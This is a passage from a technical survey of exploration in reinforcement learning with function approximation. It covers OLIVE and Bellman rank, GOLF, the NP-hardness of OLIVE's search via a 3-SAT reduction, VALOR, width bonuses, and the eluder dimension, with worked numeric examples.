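Without optimism, the agent could settle on a consistent but useless candidate. Suppose one action always gives a reward and another never does. A function that equals zero everywhere and breaks ties in favour of the unrewarded action has zero average Bellman error under any policy, because it correctly predicts what its own policy earns. OLIVE therefore never discards this function, but it chooses Q⋆ instead because Q⋆ predicts more reward.

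### Bellman rank

If each round could discard only one candidate, OLIVE might need N rounds. Jiang and colleagues bound the number of rounds by a quantity that can be small even when N is enormous. For each step h, take the matrix with one row for each candidate f and one column for each candidate g, whose entry is Eₕ(f, π_g), the error of f on data that g's policy collects. The Bellman rank M is an upper bound on the rank of these H matrices. In other words, each entry is an inner product of two vectors of M numbers, one for the policy and one for the function under test:

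Eₕ(f, π) = ⟨νₕ(π), ξₕ(f)⟩

In a block MDP, νₕ(π) lists the probability that π reaches each hidden state at step h, and ξₕ(f) lists the average error of f in each hidden state. The Bellman rank is therefore at most the number of hidden states, however many observations they produce. In a low-rank MDP, the previous state and action influence xₕ only through their d-dimensional feature vector φ(xₕ₋₁,aₕ₋₁). Then νₕ(π) is the average of this vector under π, so the rank is at most d. The agent doesn't need to know νₕ or ξₕ to run OLIVE.

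A step with two hidden states shows how this limits the number of rounds. Suppose the first policy reaches them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. A candidate with errors of −0.1 and 0.9 in the two states passes the test, because

0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

If OLIVE later selects this candidate, and the candidate's policy reaches the states with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, its average error is 0.7. OLIVE then adds a second constraint at this step. Only the error pair (0, 0) satisfies both constraints, so with exact averages this step can never cause another round.

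The general argument is the same. When OLIVE selects step h again, its candidate f has passed all earlier tests at that step, so ξₕ(f) is orthogonal to the vectors νₕ of the policies used in those tests. But f has a large error under its own policy, so ξₕ(f) is not orthogonal to νₕ(π_f), and νₕ(π_f) is therefore not a linear combination of the earlier vectors. An M-dimensional space contains at most M linearly independent vectors, so OLIVE adds constraints at most M times per step, and in at most MH rounds overall.

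Linear independence is too sensitive to error when the averages are estimated, so Jiang and colleagues instead track the volume of a region that contains the vectors ξₕ(f) of the surviving candidates. They show that each round at step h reduces this volume to at most three fifths of its previous value. For the robot in 25 rooms, with M = 100, H = 20 and ε = 0.1, their bound on the number of rounds rises from 2,000 to about 48,500.

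The Bellman rank also distinguishes the easy combination lock from the hard tree. At each step of the lock, the agent is either on the chain or in a dead end, so the rank is at most 2. In the tree with 1,048,576 final states, if there is one candidate for each possible location of the reward, the error matrix at the last step has rank 1,048,575, and the bound on the number of rounds is no better than trying every path.

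### How many episodes OLIVE needs

Up to logarithmic factors, OLIVE finds a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

M²H³A log(N/δ) / ε²

episodes. The number of possible observations does not appear. For the robot, a natural class combines each candidate decoder with every table of values for 100 hidden states and four actions. Krishnamurthy notes that the statistical complexity of such a class, which takes the place of log N, is about the number of table entries plus the logarithm of the number of decoders. With 2¹⁰⁰ decoders, this is under 500. OLIVE would still have to go through the decoders one by one.

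Modi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Model-free Representation Learning and Exploration in Low-rank MDPs*, worked out the bound for low-rank MDPs with a known reward function. The candidates have the form r + ⟨φ, θ⟩, where φ comes from the feature class Φ and θ is a vector of d weights. The number of episodes is then of order

d³AH⁵ log(|Φ|/δ) / ε².

Two factors of d come from the Bellman rank and the third from the unknown weights. The power of H rises from 3 to 5 because Modi and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at every step, instead of a total of up to 1 over the episode. OLIVE does not need the reachability assumption. But even when Φ is small enough to list, the weights θ make the class of value functions infinite, and Modi and colleagues still classify OLIVE as computationally inefficient.

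A weaker guarantee holds when the assumptions are only approximately true. If the best candidate has average Bellman errors of up to θ₀, and the matrices differ from rank-M ones by up to η, the policy loses up to a further 8H√M(θ₀ + η). For the robot, that is 1,600 times the combined error. Since the total reward is at most 1, the guarantee is informative only if the combined error is well below 1/1,600. The agent does not need to know the Bellman rank in advance, since it can start with a small guess and double it whenever OLIVE fails to finish in time.

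OLIVE takes random actions at step h, so it is restricted to finite action sets. It does not directly apply to the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem with linear dynamics and continuous actions, even though this problem has a Bellman rank of at most d² + 1 when the state has d dimensions and the candidate functions are quadratic.

### GOLF

OLIVE's average errors are a weak test, because positive and negative errors can cancel. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021), in *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, replaced them with squared errors in an algorithm called GOLF (Global Optimism based on Local Fitting). In the example with two hidden states, the candidate with errors of −0.1 and 0.9 passed the first test. Its average squared error is

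0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09,

so with enough data GOLF would already reject it.

Squared errors also create a statistical difficulty. For a given state and action, the average of (fₕ(x,a) − r − max fₕ₊₁(x′,a′))² equals the squared Bellman error (fₕ − Bfₕ₊₁)² plus the variance of the target r + max fₕ₊₁(x′,a′). This variance depends on fₕ₊₁, so a wrong candidate whose next-step values barely vary could have a smaller squared loss than Q⋆.

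GOLF removes the variance by comparing each candidate's loss with the lowest loss any function g in the class achieves on the same targets. If the class contains Bfₕ₊₁, the best g is close to it, so g's loss is almost pure noise, and subtracting it from the candidate's loss leaves the squared Bellman error. GOLF therefore needs Bellman completeness, or at least a second function class that contains all the backups. OLIVE needs only realizability, because noise averages out without a comparison function.

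In return, GOLF uses data more efficiently. It runs each optimistic policy for one episode, adds the transitions from all H steps to its data, and then chooses a new policy. After K episodes its regret is of order H√(dK log N), where d is the Bellman eluder dimension. d is small whenever the Bellman rank is small. Given completeness, it is also small when the function class has a small eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest sequence of points where each value is hard to predict from the earlier ones. For linear value functions, GOLF reduces to the earlier algorithm ELEANOR and matches its regret bound up to logarithmic factors.

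GOLF's regret bound uses a slightly different average error from OLIVE's, with the action at step h also chosen by the policy that collects the data. With this change, the rank in linear Bellman complete problems is at most the number of features, because f − Bf is linear in known features and its average depends on the policy only through the average feature vector. For the original version of the Bellman rank, which covers block MDPs with arbitrary function classes, GOLF has to take random actions, as OLIVE does. It then has no regret bound, but its bound on the number of episodes grows linearly with the Bellman rank, while OLIVE's grows quadratically.

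### Why the search is hard

Before each episode, GOLF has to solve the following problem:

maximise max f₁(x₁,a) over all f = (f₁, …, f_H) in F

subject to, for every step h,

Σ (fₕ(x,a) − r − max fₕ₊₁(x′,a′))² − min Σ (g(x,a) − r − max fₕ₊₁(x′,a′))² ≤ β.

The sums run over all transitions recorded at step h, the minimum is over all functions g in the class for that step, and β is a tolerance of order log N. Jin and colleagues remark, without proof, that in general this problem "can not be solved computationally efficiently".

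The inner maximum makes the constraints non-convex, even when the values are stored in a table. Suppose a state has value w and leads, with no reward, to a state whose two actions have values u and v. Consistency requires w = max(u, v). The choices (w, u, v) = (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) both satisfy this, but their midpoint (1, 0.5, 0.5) does not. If the policy were fixed, say to the first action, the condition would be w = u, which is linear. The search is hard because it has to choose the values and the policy together, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

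GOLF must also choose the functions for all steps jointly. Fitted Q-iteration, the classic algorithm that GOLF builds on, works backwards from the last step, with an ordinary regression at each one. GOLF cannot do this because it accepts any fₕ that fits nearly as well as the best one, and which acceptable function at the last step is most favourable depends on its effect on all the earlier steps.

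UCBVI is also optimistic but avoids this. Its bonus gives each state and action a separate upper limit, so all values can reach their limits at once, and the algorithm can compute them backwards from the final step. When a constraint instead applies to an average over several states, raising the value of one state may force down the value of another, and then no choice of values is highest for every state.

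### The NP-hardness theorem

Dann, Agarwal and colleagues (2018), in *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations*, proved that OLIVE's version of the search is intractable. They represent a candidate as a pair of a state-value function g and a policy π. OLIVE's choice is then

maximise the average of g(x₁) over g and π,

subject to, for every earlier batch of data,

|average of A · 1{a = π(x)} · (g(x) − r − g(x′))| ≤ tolerance.

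The indicator 1{a = π(x)} is 1 when the recorded action a matches π(x) and 0 otherwise. The constraints couple the two unknowns, π and g, because this indicator multiplies g.

Dann and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no implementation of OLIVE can run with a polynomial number of basic operations and calls to three standard optimisation oracles. These oracles perform cost-sensitive classification, linear programming and least-squares regression. The classification oracle receives observations with a cost for each action and returns the policy with the lowest average cost. The linear-programming oracle maximises a weighted sum of values g(x) under linear constraints.

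The proof uses tabular problems, where all three oracles are easy to implement. The classification oracle adds up the costs in each state and picks the action with the lowest total. The regression oracle averages the targets in each state. The linear-programming oracle solves an ordinary linear program with one variable per state, which the ellipsoid method can do in polynomial time. If a polynomial number of these calls were enough, OLIVE would run in polynomial time on every tabular problem. But Dann and colleagues show that its search problem is NP-hard even there, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for 3-SAT and every other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

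### The reduction on a small instance

3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations by "or". Take three variables u, v and w and two clauses:

C₁ = u or v or not w

C₂ = not u or not v or w

Dann and colleagues turn such a formula into a three-step environment. For this formula, the environment has nine states: a start state, one state for each clause, and six end states ("u true", "u false", "v true", "v false", "w true" and "w false"). For each variable, one end state gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0.

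A clause state has seven actions, one for each assignment of its three variables that satisfies the clause. In C₁, for example, the agent can choose "u true, v false, w true". It then moves to the end state "u true", "v false" or "w true", each with probability 1/3. C₁ has no action for "u false, v false, w true", the only assignment that makes the clause false.

The start state has six actions:

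- "Try u", "try v" and "try w" lead to one of the variable's two end states, each with probability 1/2.
- "Try C₁" and "try C₂" lead to that clause state, at a penalty of 1/2 (in general, one divided by the number of clauses).
- "Solve" leads to a random clause state at no cost.

OLIVE can reach a hard search problem after six rounds. In the first two rounds, it selects functions that give the value 1 to "try C₁" or "try C₂" and to the clause state that follows, but 0 to the end states. The error in the clause state produces the constraint that the value of a clause state must equal the average value of the three end states the chosen action leads to.

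In the next three rounds, OLIVE selects functions that give the value 1 to both end states of a variable. The agent tries that variable and receives 1 only half the time. This produces the constraint

g(u true) + g(u false) = 1,

and likewise for v and w. In the sixth round, the error is at the start state, and the resulting constraint makes its value consistent with whichever action the policy takes there.

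OLIVE must now find the highest value for the start state that these constraints allow. Trying a variable gives 1/2, and trying a clause gives at most 1 − 1/2. Only "solve" can give 1, and only if both clause states have value 1. Each clause state must then have an action whose three end states all have value 1. Since the values of a variable's two end states add up to 1, the opposite end states must have value 0, so the values define a single assignment that satisfies every clause. In this example, "u true, v false, w true" works. Conversely, any satisfying assignment gives the start state value 1. OLIVE's optimistic value is therefore 1 exactly when the formula has a solution.

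For example, the formula made of all eight distinct clauses that use the same three variables has no solution, because every assignment makes exactly one clause false. In its environment, seven clause states can have the value 1. The best action in the eighth leads to two end states of value 1 and one of value 0, for an average of 2/3. The highest value that the constraints allow is therefore (7 + 2/3)/8 = 23/24, compared with 1 for a formula that has a solution.

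One can check every assignment of three variables by hand, but 100 variables have 2¹⁰⁰ assignments. Linear programming helps only once the policy is fixed, and with 100 clauses there are 7¹⁰⁰ ways to choose the actions in the clause states.

### The scope of the theorem

The theorem applies only to OLIVE, and the environments in its proof are easy for other algorithms. UCBVI, for example, would keep a separate count for each end state and learn its reward after a few visits. OLIVE has difficulty because it records only the average reward of each pair of end states, so it must consider every way of dividing that average between them.

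OLIVE's description doesn't specify which function to choose when several predict the same highest value, or which time step to choose when several have a large error. The proof also relies on Dann and colleagues making these choices in the way that leads to the hard problem, so a particular tie-breaking rule might avoid this sequence of rounds. The search remains NP-hard even if OLIVE accepts a solution within a polynomially small error of the best, and a larger construction extends the result to a variant that adds constraints at all time steps at once. The theorem does not cover GOLF, whose squared errors lead to different constraints.

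Krishnamurthy compares OLIVE with early algorithms for contextual bandits, the one-step case of reinforcement learning. Those algorithms had optimal regret but had to enumerate all the policies, and researchers later found oracle-efficient replacements. Krishnamurthy believes that no efficient algorithm can solve every problem with OLIVE's kind of structure, but expects progress on special cases such as block and low-rank MDPs. Lower bounds that apply to every algorithm came later and rest on cryptographic assumptions.

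### VALOR

Dann and colleagues also gave an oracle-efficient algorithm for one such special case, a block MDP whose hidden states change deterministically. The pictures and rewards can still be random. A given sequence of moves always leaves the robot in the same room, facing the same direction, but the camera picture varies. Visual grid worlds in Minecraft, which researchers use as benchmarks, often have this property.

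The algorithm, VALOR (Values stored Locally for RL), uses a class of state-value functions and a class of policies, and needs only realizability for both. It explores the tree of action sequences by depth-first search. With four actions and 20 steps, this tree has about 1.1 trillion complete paths, so it has to detect when a new path leads to a hidden state it has already explored.

VALOR needs no decoder to determine whether to explore beyond a new path. The agent follows the path several times and collects pictures from its end. VALOR then computes the highest and lowest average value that any function in the class assigns to these pictures, among functions that agree with the stored values of all the states explored so far at that step. If the path leads to an explored state, its pictures come from the same distribution as the old ones, so the two averages nearly coincide. When they do,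 VALOR uses their midpoint as the value and stops exploring along this path. Otherwise, it explores the paths that continue from there.

Both computations are linear programs over the value functions. Once VALOR has a value for the state that follows each action, it computes the current state's value by choosing the policy with the highest average of reward plus next value. The next values are already fixed, so this is a cost-sensitive classification problem. VALOR thus never chooses a policy and a value function together, which avoids the coupling in OLIVE. An earlier algorithm for the same setting, LSVEE, explored the tree in a similar way but tested Bellman errors of Q-functions, where each value depends on a maximum over actions.

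The test can make one kind of mistake, which occurs when all the remaining functions happen to agree on the value of a state that the agent has never explored. VALOR then has the correct value for that state but hasn't learned how to achieve it. To catch this, VALOR runs the policy it has computed and compares the reward with its prediction. If the reward is too low, the policy probably passes through such a state, and VALOR resumes its search along the paths the policy just took.

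Up to constants and logarithms, VALOR makes MH²/ε calls to the classification oracle and A times as many to the linear-programming oracle, where M is the largest number of hidden states at any step. For the robot, this comes to 400,000 and 1.6 million calls. The number of episodes is of order

M³H⁸A log(|G||Π|/δ) / ε⁵,

where |G| and |Π| are the sizes of the two classes, again up to logarithms. The bounds for the robot compare as follows, without logarithms, class sizes and constants:

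| Algorithm | Main conditions | Episodes for the robot | Efficient with standard oracles |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLIVE | Realizability | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | No |
| GOLF | Realizability and completeness | 3.2 × 10⁸ | No known method |
| VALOR | Realizability, deterministic hidden states | 1.0 × 10²² | Yes |

These are upper bounds, and VALOR may need far fewer episodes in practice. The bounds are large partly because VALOR makes weak assumptions. Dann and colleagues describe a second algorithm for deterministic hidden states that needs about M³H³A/ε² episodes, or 3.2 × 10¹² for the robot. For every policy that the agent might follow afterwards, this algorithm requires the policy class to contain a policy that chooses the best current action, a condition similar to completeness. Its analysis also assumes that the oracles make no errors.

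VALOR can rely on realizability alone because it stores the values of individual states. A simpler method would fit one value function to the data at each step, working backwards as in fitted Q-iteration. Dann and colleagues construct an example with two chains of states where this fails. The agent chooses a chain with its first action. The better chain gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + ε, and the other with probability 1/2. The function class contains only the true value function and a wrong one, which overestimates the value of the worse chain by ε at its first state, with the error halving at each later state.

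At the end of the chain the two functions are almost identical, so noise can make the wrong one fit better. The error can then double with each step backwards, until the two chains look equally good at the start. With 20 steps and ε = 0.1, unless the method has about 3.4 trillion samples from every state, it has at least a 1/4 probability of returning a policy at least ε worse than the best. Completeness would rule this example out, because the class lacks the backup of the wrong function. In VALOR, the stored values do not have to come from any function in the class, and their errors add up from step to step rather than doubling.

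Random transitions remove this protection, because the agent can no longer return to a chosen hidden state by repeating its actions. It can then test only the average value of a mixture of states. Dann and colleagues give an example in which most policies lead to the same even mixture at the second step. The agent can't infer from the average value of that mixture that one state is much better than the others, so an algorithm that relies on constraints on such averages can miss that state.

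## Exploration bonuses for non-linear functions since 2020

OLIVE and GOLF are hard to run because they choose the values for all time steps together. With an exploration bonus, the agent can instead work backwards through the episode, using one regression per step. But the elliptical bonus is defined for linear functions of known features. For other function classes, the agent can measure its uncertainty about a state and action by how much the functions that fit its data differ there.

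### The width

Let f̂ be the function that best fits the data at some time step. The agent keeps a version space of all functions in the class F whose predictions on past data are close to those of f̂:

Σ (f(xᵢ,aᵢ) − f̂(xᵢ,aᵢ))² ≤ β²

The width at (x,a) is the largest disagreement between two functions f and f′ in this version space:

w(x,a) = max (f(x,a) − f′(x,a))

In a table, N visits to a pair let its value differ from f̂ by at most β/√N in either direction, so the width is 2β/√N. If f(x,a) = ⟨φ(x,a), θ⟩, the sum of squares equals (θ − θ̂)ᵀΛ(θ − θ̂) with Λ = Σ φφᵀ, and the version space is the ellipsoid from linear bandits. If the data cover every direction, the highest prediction over the ellipsoid is β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) above that of f̂, and the lowest is the same amount below. Therefore

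w(x,a) = 2β √(φ(x,a)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(x,a)),

which is twice the elliptical bonus.

For non-linear functions, the function class determines how experience carries over to new states, so the agent doesn't need a fixed feature vector to compare them with earlier ones. When the robot with the camera sees a new picture of a room it has often visited, the width is small if all the functions that fit its data treat the picture like earlier ones of that room, and large if some of them treat it like a picture of an unexplored room.

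### Regression with a width bonus

Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang (2020) extended LSVI-UCB to non-linear functions in *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation*. Their algorithm, F-LSVI, also works backwards through the episode, but its regression finds the best-fitting function f̂ₕ in F, which need not be linear. The width b around f̂ₕ, computed from a reduced copy of the data, replaces the elliptical bonus. The algorithm also pools the data from all time steps, because the transition probabilities are the same at every step in this setting.

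With high probability, the true backup BQₕ₊₁ lies in the version space around f̂ₕ. Since b is the largest disagreement between any two members, f̂ₕ + b is at least BQₕ₊₁, and the usual backward induction gives local optimism.

This argument requires F to contain BQₕ₊₁. Ordinary Bellman completeness does not guarantee that, because Qₕ₊₁ includes a bonus and a cap and may lie outside F. Wang and colleagues therefore assume a stronger form of completeness. For every function V from states to numbers between 0 and H, the class must contain

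r(x,a) + Σ T(x′|x,a) · V(x′).

Every linear MDP has this property, but in general, requiring it restricts the environment severely. As V varies, these backups fill a region whose dimension is the rank of the transition matrix, so a class of limited complexity can contain them all only if the rank is limited too. F can still be non-linear, because the required region isn't known in advance. In a low-rank MDP, for example, F can consist of all linear functions of each candidate feature map.

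Wang and colleagues argue that a sufficiently expressive class, such as deep neural networks, approximately satisfies the assumption, and they extend their regret bound to allow small violations. However, a more expressive class also has larger complexity measures, which increase the regret bound.

### Sensitivity sampling

The reduced copy of the data limits the number of possible bonuses. As with LSVI-UCB, the proof must allow for every function that Qₕ₊₁ could be, including its bonus. In LSVI-UCB, a d × d matrix determines the bonus, but the width for a general class depends on all past states and actions. Without the reduced copy, the number of possible bonuses would grow exponentially with the amount of data, and the tolerance β² would have to grow in proportion to the data.

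F-LSVI keeps the list short by sampling the pairs that matter most. The sensitivity of a pair z = (x,a) is the largest share it can have in the disagreement between two functions:

max (f(z) − f′(z))² / Σ (f(zᵢ) − f′(zᵢ))²

The maximum runs over functions whose total disagreement on the data is not negligible. The algorithm keeps each pair with a probability proportional to its sensitivity, capped at 1, and weights each kept pair by the inverse of that probability. This preserves every sum of squared differences on average.

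Suppose an agent uses linear functions of two features and has tried (1, 0) 99 times and (0, 1) once. Each observation of (1, 0) has sensitivity 1/99, and the observation of (0, 1) has sensitivity 1. The algorithm always keeps the observation of (0, 1), while the others are interchangeable. If it instead sampled one observation in ten uniformly, it would drop the observation of (0, 1) nine times out of ten, leaving the agent with no data on the second feature.

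The sensitivities in this example add up to 2, the number of features. For a general class F, Wang and colleagues prove that their sum is at most the eluder dimension of F, a measure of complexity explained below, times logarithmic factors. This limits the number of distinct pairs in the sample, and therefore the number of possible bonuses. But the constants are so large that the limit doesn't matter in problems of moderate size. With an eluder dimension of 10, H = 20, a million steps and δ = 0.05, the limit is more than 100 million pairs.

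The resulting regret is, up to logarithms, of order

H · D · √(T · log N_F · log N_Z),

where D is the eluder dimension, T is the total number of steps, and N_F and N_Z are the numbers of functions and of state–action pairs needed to approximate all the others closely. For linear functions, D and the two logarithms are all of order d, so the bound is of order d²H√T. This is √d times the corresponding bound for LSVI-UCB, and a more specialised analysis removes the difference. For a table with 100 states, four actions and 20 steps, the general bound is about 1,800 times the best known one, before constants and logarithms.

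### Computing the width

Each regression is a single call to a least-squares oracle. The width requires two constrained searches, one for the highest and one for the lowest value at (x,a) within the version space. The agent needs the width for every action at every recorded next state, because the widths enter the regression targets. After 1,000 episodes of 20 steps with four actions, the agent must compute about 1.5 million widths before the next episode.

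For linear functions, the formula gives each width directly. A regression oracle is also enough to compute the widths if the class is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of two of its members. To find the highest value at (x,a), the agent adds an imaginary observation there with a target above any possible value. It then refits the function, using the predictions of f̂ as targets for the old data, and raises the weight of the imaginary observation until the squared differences on the old data reach β². Repeating this with a very low target gives the lowest value.

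The class of neural networks of a fixed size is not convex, because representing the average of two networks generally takes twice as many neurons. As the weight increases, the best fit can therefore jump from one function to a very different one and skip the function the agent is looking for.

Estimating the sensitivities raises a similar problem. Wang and colleagues can do this efficiently if there is an efficient test for whether past data determine the value at a new state-action pair to within a given error. They describe F-LSVI as computationally efficient, but for general function classes this depends on being able to solve these subproblems.

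### The eluder dimension

Russo and Van Roy, in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration* (2013), introduced the eluder dimension for bandits. A point z is ε-dependent on earlier points z₁, …, zₙ if any two functions in the class that satisfy

√(Σ (f(zᵢ) − f′(zᵢ))²) ≤ ε

also differ by at most ε at z. Otherwise z is ε-independent, which means that two functions can nearly agree on all the earlier points and still disagree at z. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every point is ε′-independent of those before it.

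The dimension limits how often an agent can meet a large width. Suppose the width at a new point exceeds ε. Then two functions differ there by more than ε, although their squared differences on all past data add up to at most 4β². If the point is ε-dependent on some group of past points, these functions must have squared differences of more than ε² in that group. The point can therefore be ε-dependent on fewer than 4β²/ε² separate groups. But in a long sequence of such points, some point must depend on many separate groups, because a group in which every point is independent of its predecessors has at most D members. Widths above ε can thus occur at most

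(4β²/ε² + 1) · D

times. With β = 1, D = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 4,010 times, however many states and actions there are.

For a table, D is at most the number of state–action pairs. It is of order d log(1/ε) for linear functions of d features, and d² log(1/ε) for quadratic functions. A generalised linear model adds a factor of r², where r is the ratio of the link's steepest slope to its shallowest. This factor is about 30 million for the steep logistic curve, where r is about 5,500.

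Measures from supervised learning cannot replace the eluder dimension. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) shows this for the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that a class can label in every possible way. Suppose there are 1,000 actions, and the class contains the zero function and one function for each action, equal to 1 at that action and 0 at the rest. The VC dimension is only 1, and predicting zero everywhere is wrong for at most one action. But an agent has to try the actions one by one to find the reward, and the eluder dimension reflects this difficulty because it is 1,000.

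Until 2021, the known examples of function classes with small eluder dimension were essentially tables, linear functions and generalised linear functions. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) added a very different example, parity functions. A parity function multiplies some subset of its d inputs, each of which is 1 or −1. Parities are linear in arithmetic modulo 2, so their eluder dimension is at most d. Writing them as a generalised linear model with an increasing link takes at least 2^(d/2) − 1 features, which is over a million when d = 40. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes from such examples that bounds based on the eluder dimension are far more powerful than similar bounds for linear or generalised linear models.

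The Bellman eluder dimension, which appears in GOLF's regret bound, applies the same idea to Bellman errors averaged over the states a policy visits. Each "point" is now a distribution μ over states and actions at step h, and each function is a Bellman error fₕ − Bfₕ₊₁. A distribution μ is ε-independent of μ₁, …, μₙ if, for some f in the class,

√(Σ (average of fₕ − Bfₕ₊₁ under μᵢ)²) ≤ ε,

while the average under μ is larger than ε in absolute value. The dimension is again the length of the longest sequence of this kind, for the worst time step.

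If each decoder in the robot's class misreads a different picture, the robot can encounter as many surprising pictures as there are decoders, so the ordinary eluder dimension may be enormous. But averages over the pictures from each hidden state depend on only 100 numbers, however many pictures there are. Global optimism can use this because it tests averages along whole policies. A width bonus must be small at individual pictures, so the bound for F-LSVI uses the ordinary eluder dimension.

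### One ReLU unit

Even a single neuron can have an exponentially large eluder dimension. Suppose the actions are the vectors a of length 1 in d dimensions, and the reward is

max(0, ⟨θ, a⟩ − 0.9)

for an unknown θ, also of length 1. This is one rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The reward is zero unless the action is within about 26 degrees of θ, and it reaches its maximum of 0.1 at a = θ.

A query with zero reward rules out only the vectors θ within 26 degrees of that action. They form a cap on the sphere, whose share of the surface shrinks exponentially with the dimension:

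| Dimension d | Share of the sphere that one query rules out |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 20 |
| 10 | less than 1 in 3,500 |
| 20 | less than 1 in 14 million |
| 50 | less than 1 in 9 × 10¹⁷ |

If θ is uniformly random and d = 20, an agent has at most a 7 percent chance of seeing any reward in a million queries. The same caps give a long eluder sequence, built by adding actions one at a time, each more than 26 degrees from all earlier ones, until no more fit. The caps around these actions cover the sphere, so in 20 dimensions the sequence has more than 14 million actions. For each action, some function in the class is 0.1 there and zero at all the others. No value can therefore be predicted from the rest, even though a ReLU unit with 20 inputs has only 21 parameters.

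Li and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension of a ReLU unit is at least (R/4ε)^(d/2), where R bounds the size of the weights and bias. Dong, Yang and Ma (2022), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, independently found an exponential bound. They also proved that any algorithm, optimistic or not, needs a number of samples exponential in d to find a nearly optimal action for every ReLU unit, even when rewards have no noise.

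### Over-exploration and local maxima

An optimistic agent that uses two-layer networks can explore for an exponentially long time even when the true reward is simple. Dong and colleagues consider a noise-free linear reward ⟨θ, a⟩. An agent that assumed a linear reward would find θ after d queries. But a class of two-layer networks with d hidden neurons also contains functions that fit all past rewards and add a narrow bump somewhere the agent has not looked. The optimistic agent tries the location of the bump, finds nothing, and moves on to another, eliminating only a tiny part of the class each time.

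The agent is right to look for bumps if it must find the best action for every network in the class. An agent that stopped looking early would do well in the linear environment but could miss a much better action in an environment with a bump. Dong and colleagues therefore relax the goal to finding an approximate local maximum, an action that no small change would noticeably improve.

ViOlin (Virtual Ascent with Online Model Learner) takes the action with the highest average predicted reward, without adding an exploration bonus. It trains its model to predict the reward and the reward's slope and curvature. To measure the slope in a random direction u, it compares the rewards at the current action a and at a + αu for a very small α, which requires rewards without noise. If a is not near a local maximum, accurate predictions of slope and curvature ensure that the model predicts a higher reward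 for some nearby action, and the real reward improves too.

For two-layer networks, ViOlin's total shortfall after T rounds, relative to the worst approximate local maximum, is of order T^(3/4)/ε², up to logarithms. Here ε is the largest slope that still counts as flat. This bound does not grow with a power of the number of action dimensions. When every local maximum is also a global one, as with linear rewards and networks that are concave in the action, ViOlin finds the best action. The method extends to reinforcement learning with deterministic transitions and randomised policies, under smoothness assumptions.

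A guarantee of finding an approximate local maximum is of little use when reward is sparse. With a single ReLU unit, almost every action earns zero reward, as do the actions near it, so it counts as a local maximum. The combination lock has the same problem. A policy that flips a coin at each of 20 steps almost never opens the lock, but its value changes at a rate of less than 0.00001 as the probabilities of the correct actions change, so it counts as an approximate local maximum unless ε is extremely small.

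### Large dimensions in easy problems

The eluder dimension is the length of the longest possible sequence of points, in any order, in which each point's value can still be a surprise given the earlier ones. This length does not depend on which states the environment produces, so a large eluder dimension does not prove that a particular task is hard. Li and colleagues note that bounds based on it can be too loose.

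Threshold functions are a simple example. On a line of 1,024 points, each function is 0 up to some position and 1 from there on. Their eluder dimension is 1,024, because a learner that starts at one end and moves one point at a time can be surprised at every step. Binary search, however, finds the threshold in about ten queries. Dong and colleagues make a similar observation about linear rewards with only s non-zero weights out of d. The eluder dimension is still of order d, but without noise a binary search needs only about s log d queries.

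A separate lower bound for all algorithms shows that the class of ReLU units is hard in the worst case. It does not show whether a trained network on a real task behaves like a narrow bump in a random direction. A steep slope towards the reward, or a useful starting policy, would make the task much easier.

Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, reduce the pessimism by counting only surprises from functions close to the true one. They measure a function f by its excess loss ψ(z), the amount by which its average loss at z exceeds that of the true function. A new point z is then independent of earlier points at scale ω if, for some f,

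Σ ψ(zᵢ) ≤ ω and ψ(z) > ω.

The localised eluder dimension allows only scales ω between ε and a small upper limit σ, whereas the usual eluder dimension allows every scale above ε. The analysis counts rounds with errors above σ separately, and the algorithm does not have to change.

Bakhtiari and colleagues apply this to logistic models of costs, with d features and weights of length up to S. They prove that the global dimension can be exponential in S, while the localised one is at most of order d log(1 + S²/ε) for small enough σ. The exponential lower bound has a very small constant in the exponent, so it exceeds d only if both S and d are above about 50,000. The improvement in the regret bound matters at ordinary values of S and d. Its leading term shrinks with the square root of the best action's average cost, so a cost of 0.0001 makes it a hundred times smaller. The factor eˢ, about 22,000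 for S = 10, appears only in a term that grows logarithmically with the number of rounds.

Localisation doesn't help with the ReLU unit. If the true reward is zero everywhere, the functions close to it still include narrow bumps of every small height, so just as many surprises remain possible. Localisation also doesn't make the optimistic search easier. For bandits with suitably smooth losses, Bakhtiari and colleagues give a convex relaxation, an easier problem that can be solved in place of the original. Their algorithm for longer episodes, a version of GOLF with other loss functions, still has to find the most favourable function in the whole version space.

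### Bonus oracles

Many later algorithms keep the regression of F-LSVI and assume that something else computes the bonus. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation*, do this for an agent that starts with a Q-function trained on earlier data. They measure uncertainty by

D²(z) = max (f(z) − f′(z))² / (λ + Σ (f(zᵢ) − f′(zᵢ))²),

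where the maximum runs over all pairs of functions in the class. Instead of fixing a tolerance and looking for the largest disagreement, this formula compares the disagreement at z with the total disagreement on past data. For linear functions it again gives a form of the elliptical bonus. The worst-case sum of D² along a sequence, with each term capped at H², is the generalised eluder dimension.

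The bonus oracle returns a number between D² and C·D², where C is a fixed constant. This approximation affects the regret only by a constant factor, but assuming the oracle exists does not explain how to compute such a number for a neural network. The theoretical algorithm also performs its regressions over a finite list of functions that approximates the class, and this list is impractically long for neural networks.

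The agent uses the bonus to decide where to trust its initial Q-function. Li and Zhang assume that each initial value is either exactly right or wrong by at least a known gap. At each state and action, the agent computes an upper and a lower estimate of the optimal value. If both are within half the gap of the initial value, the initial value must be right, and the agent uses it. Otherwise it keeps the optimistic estimate.

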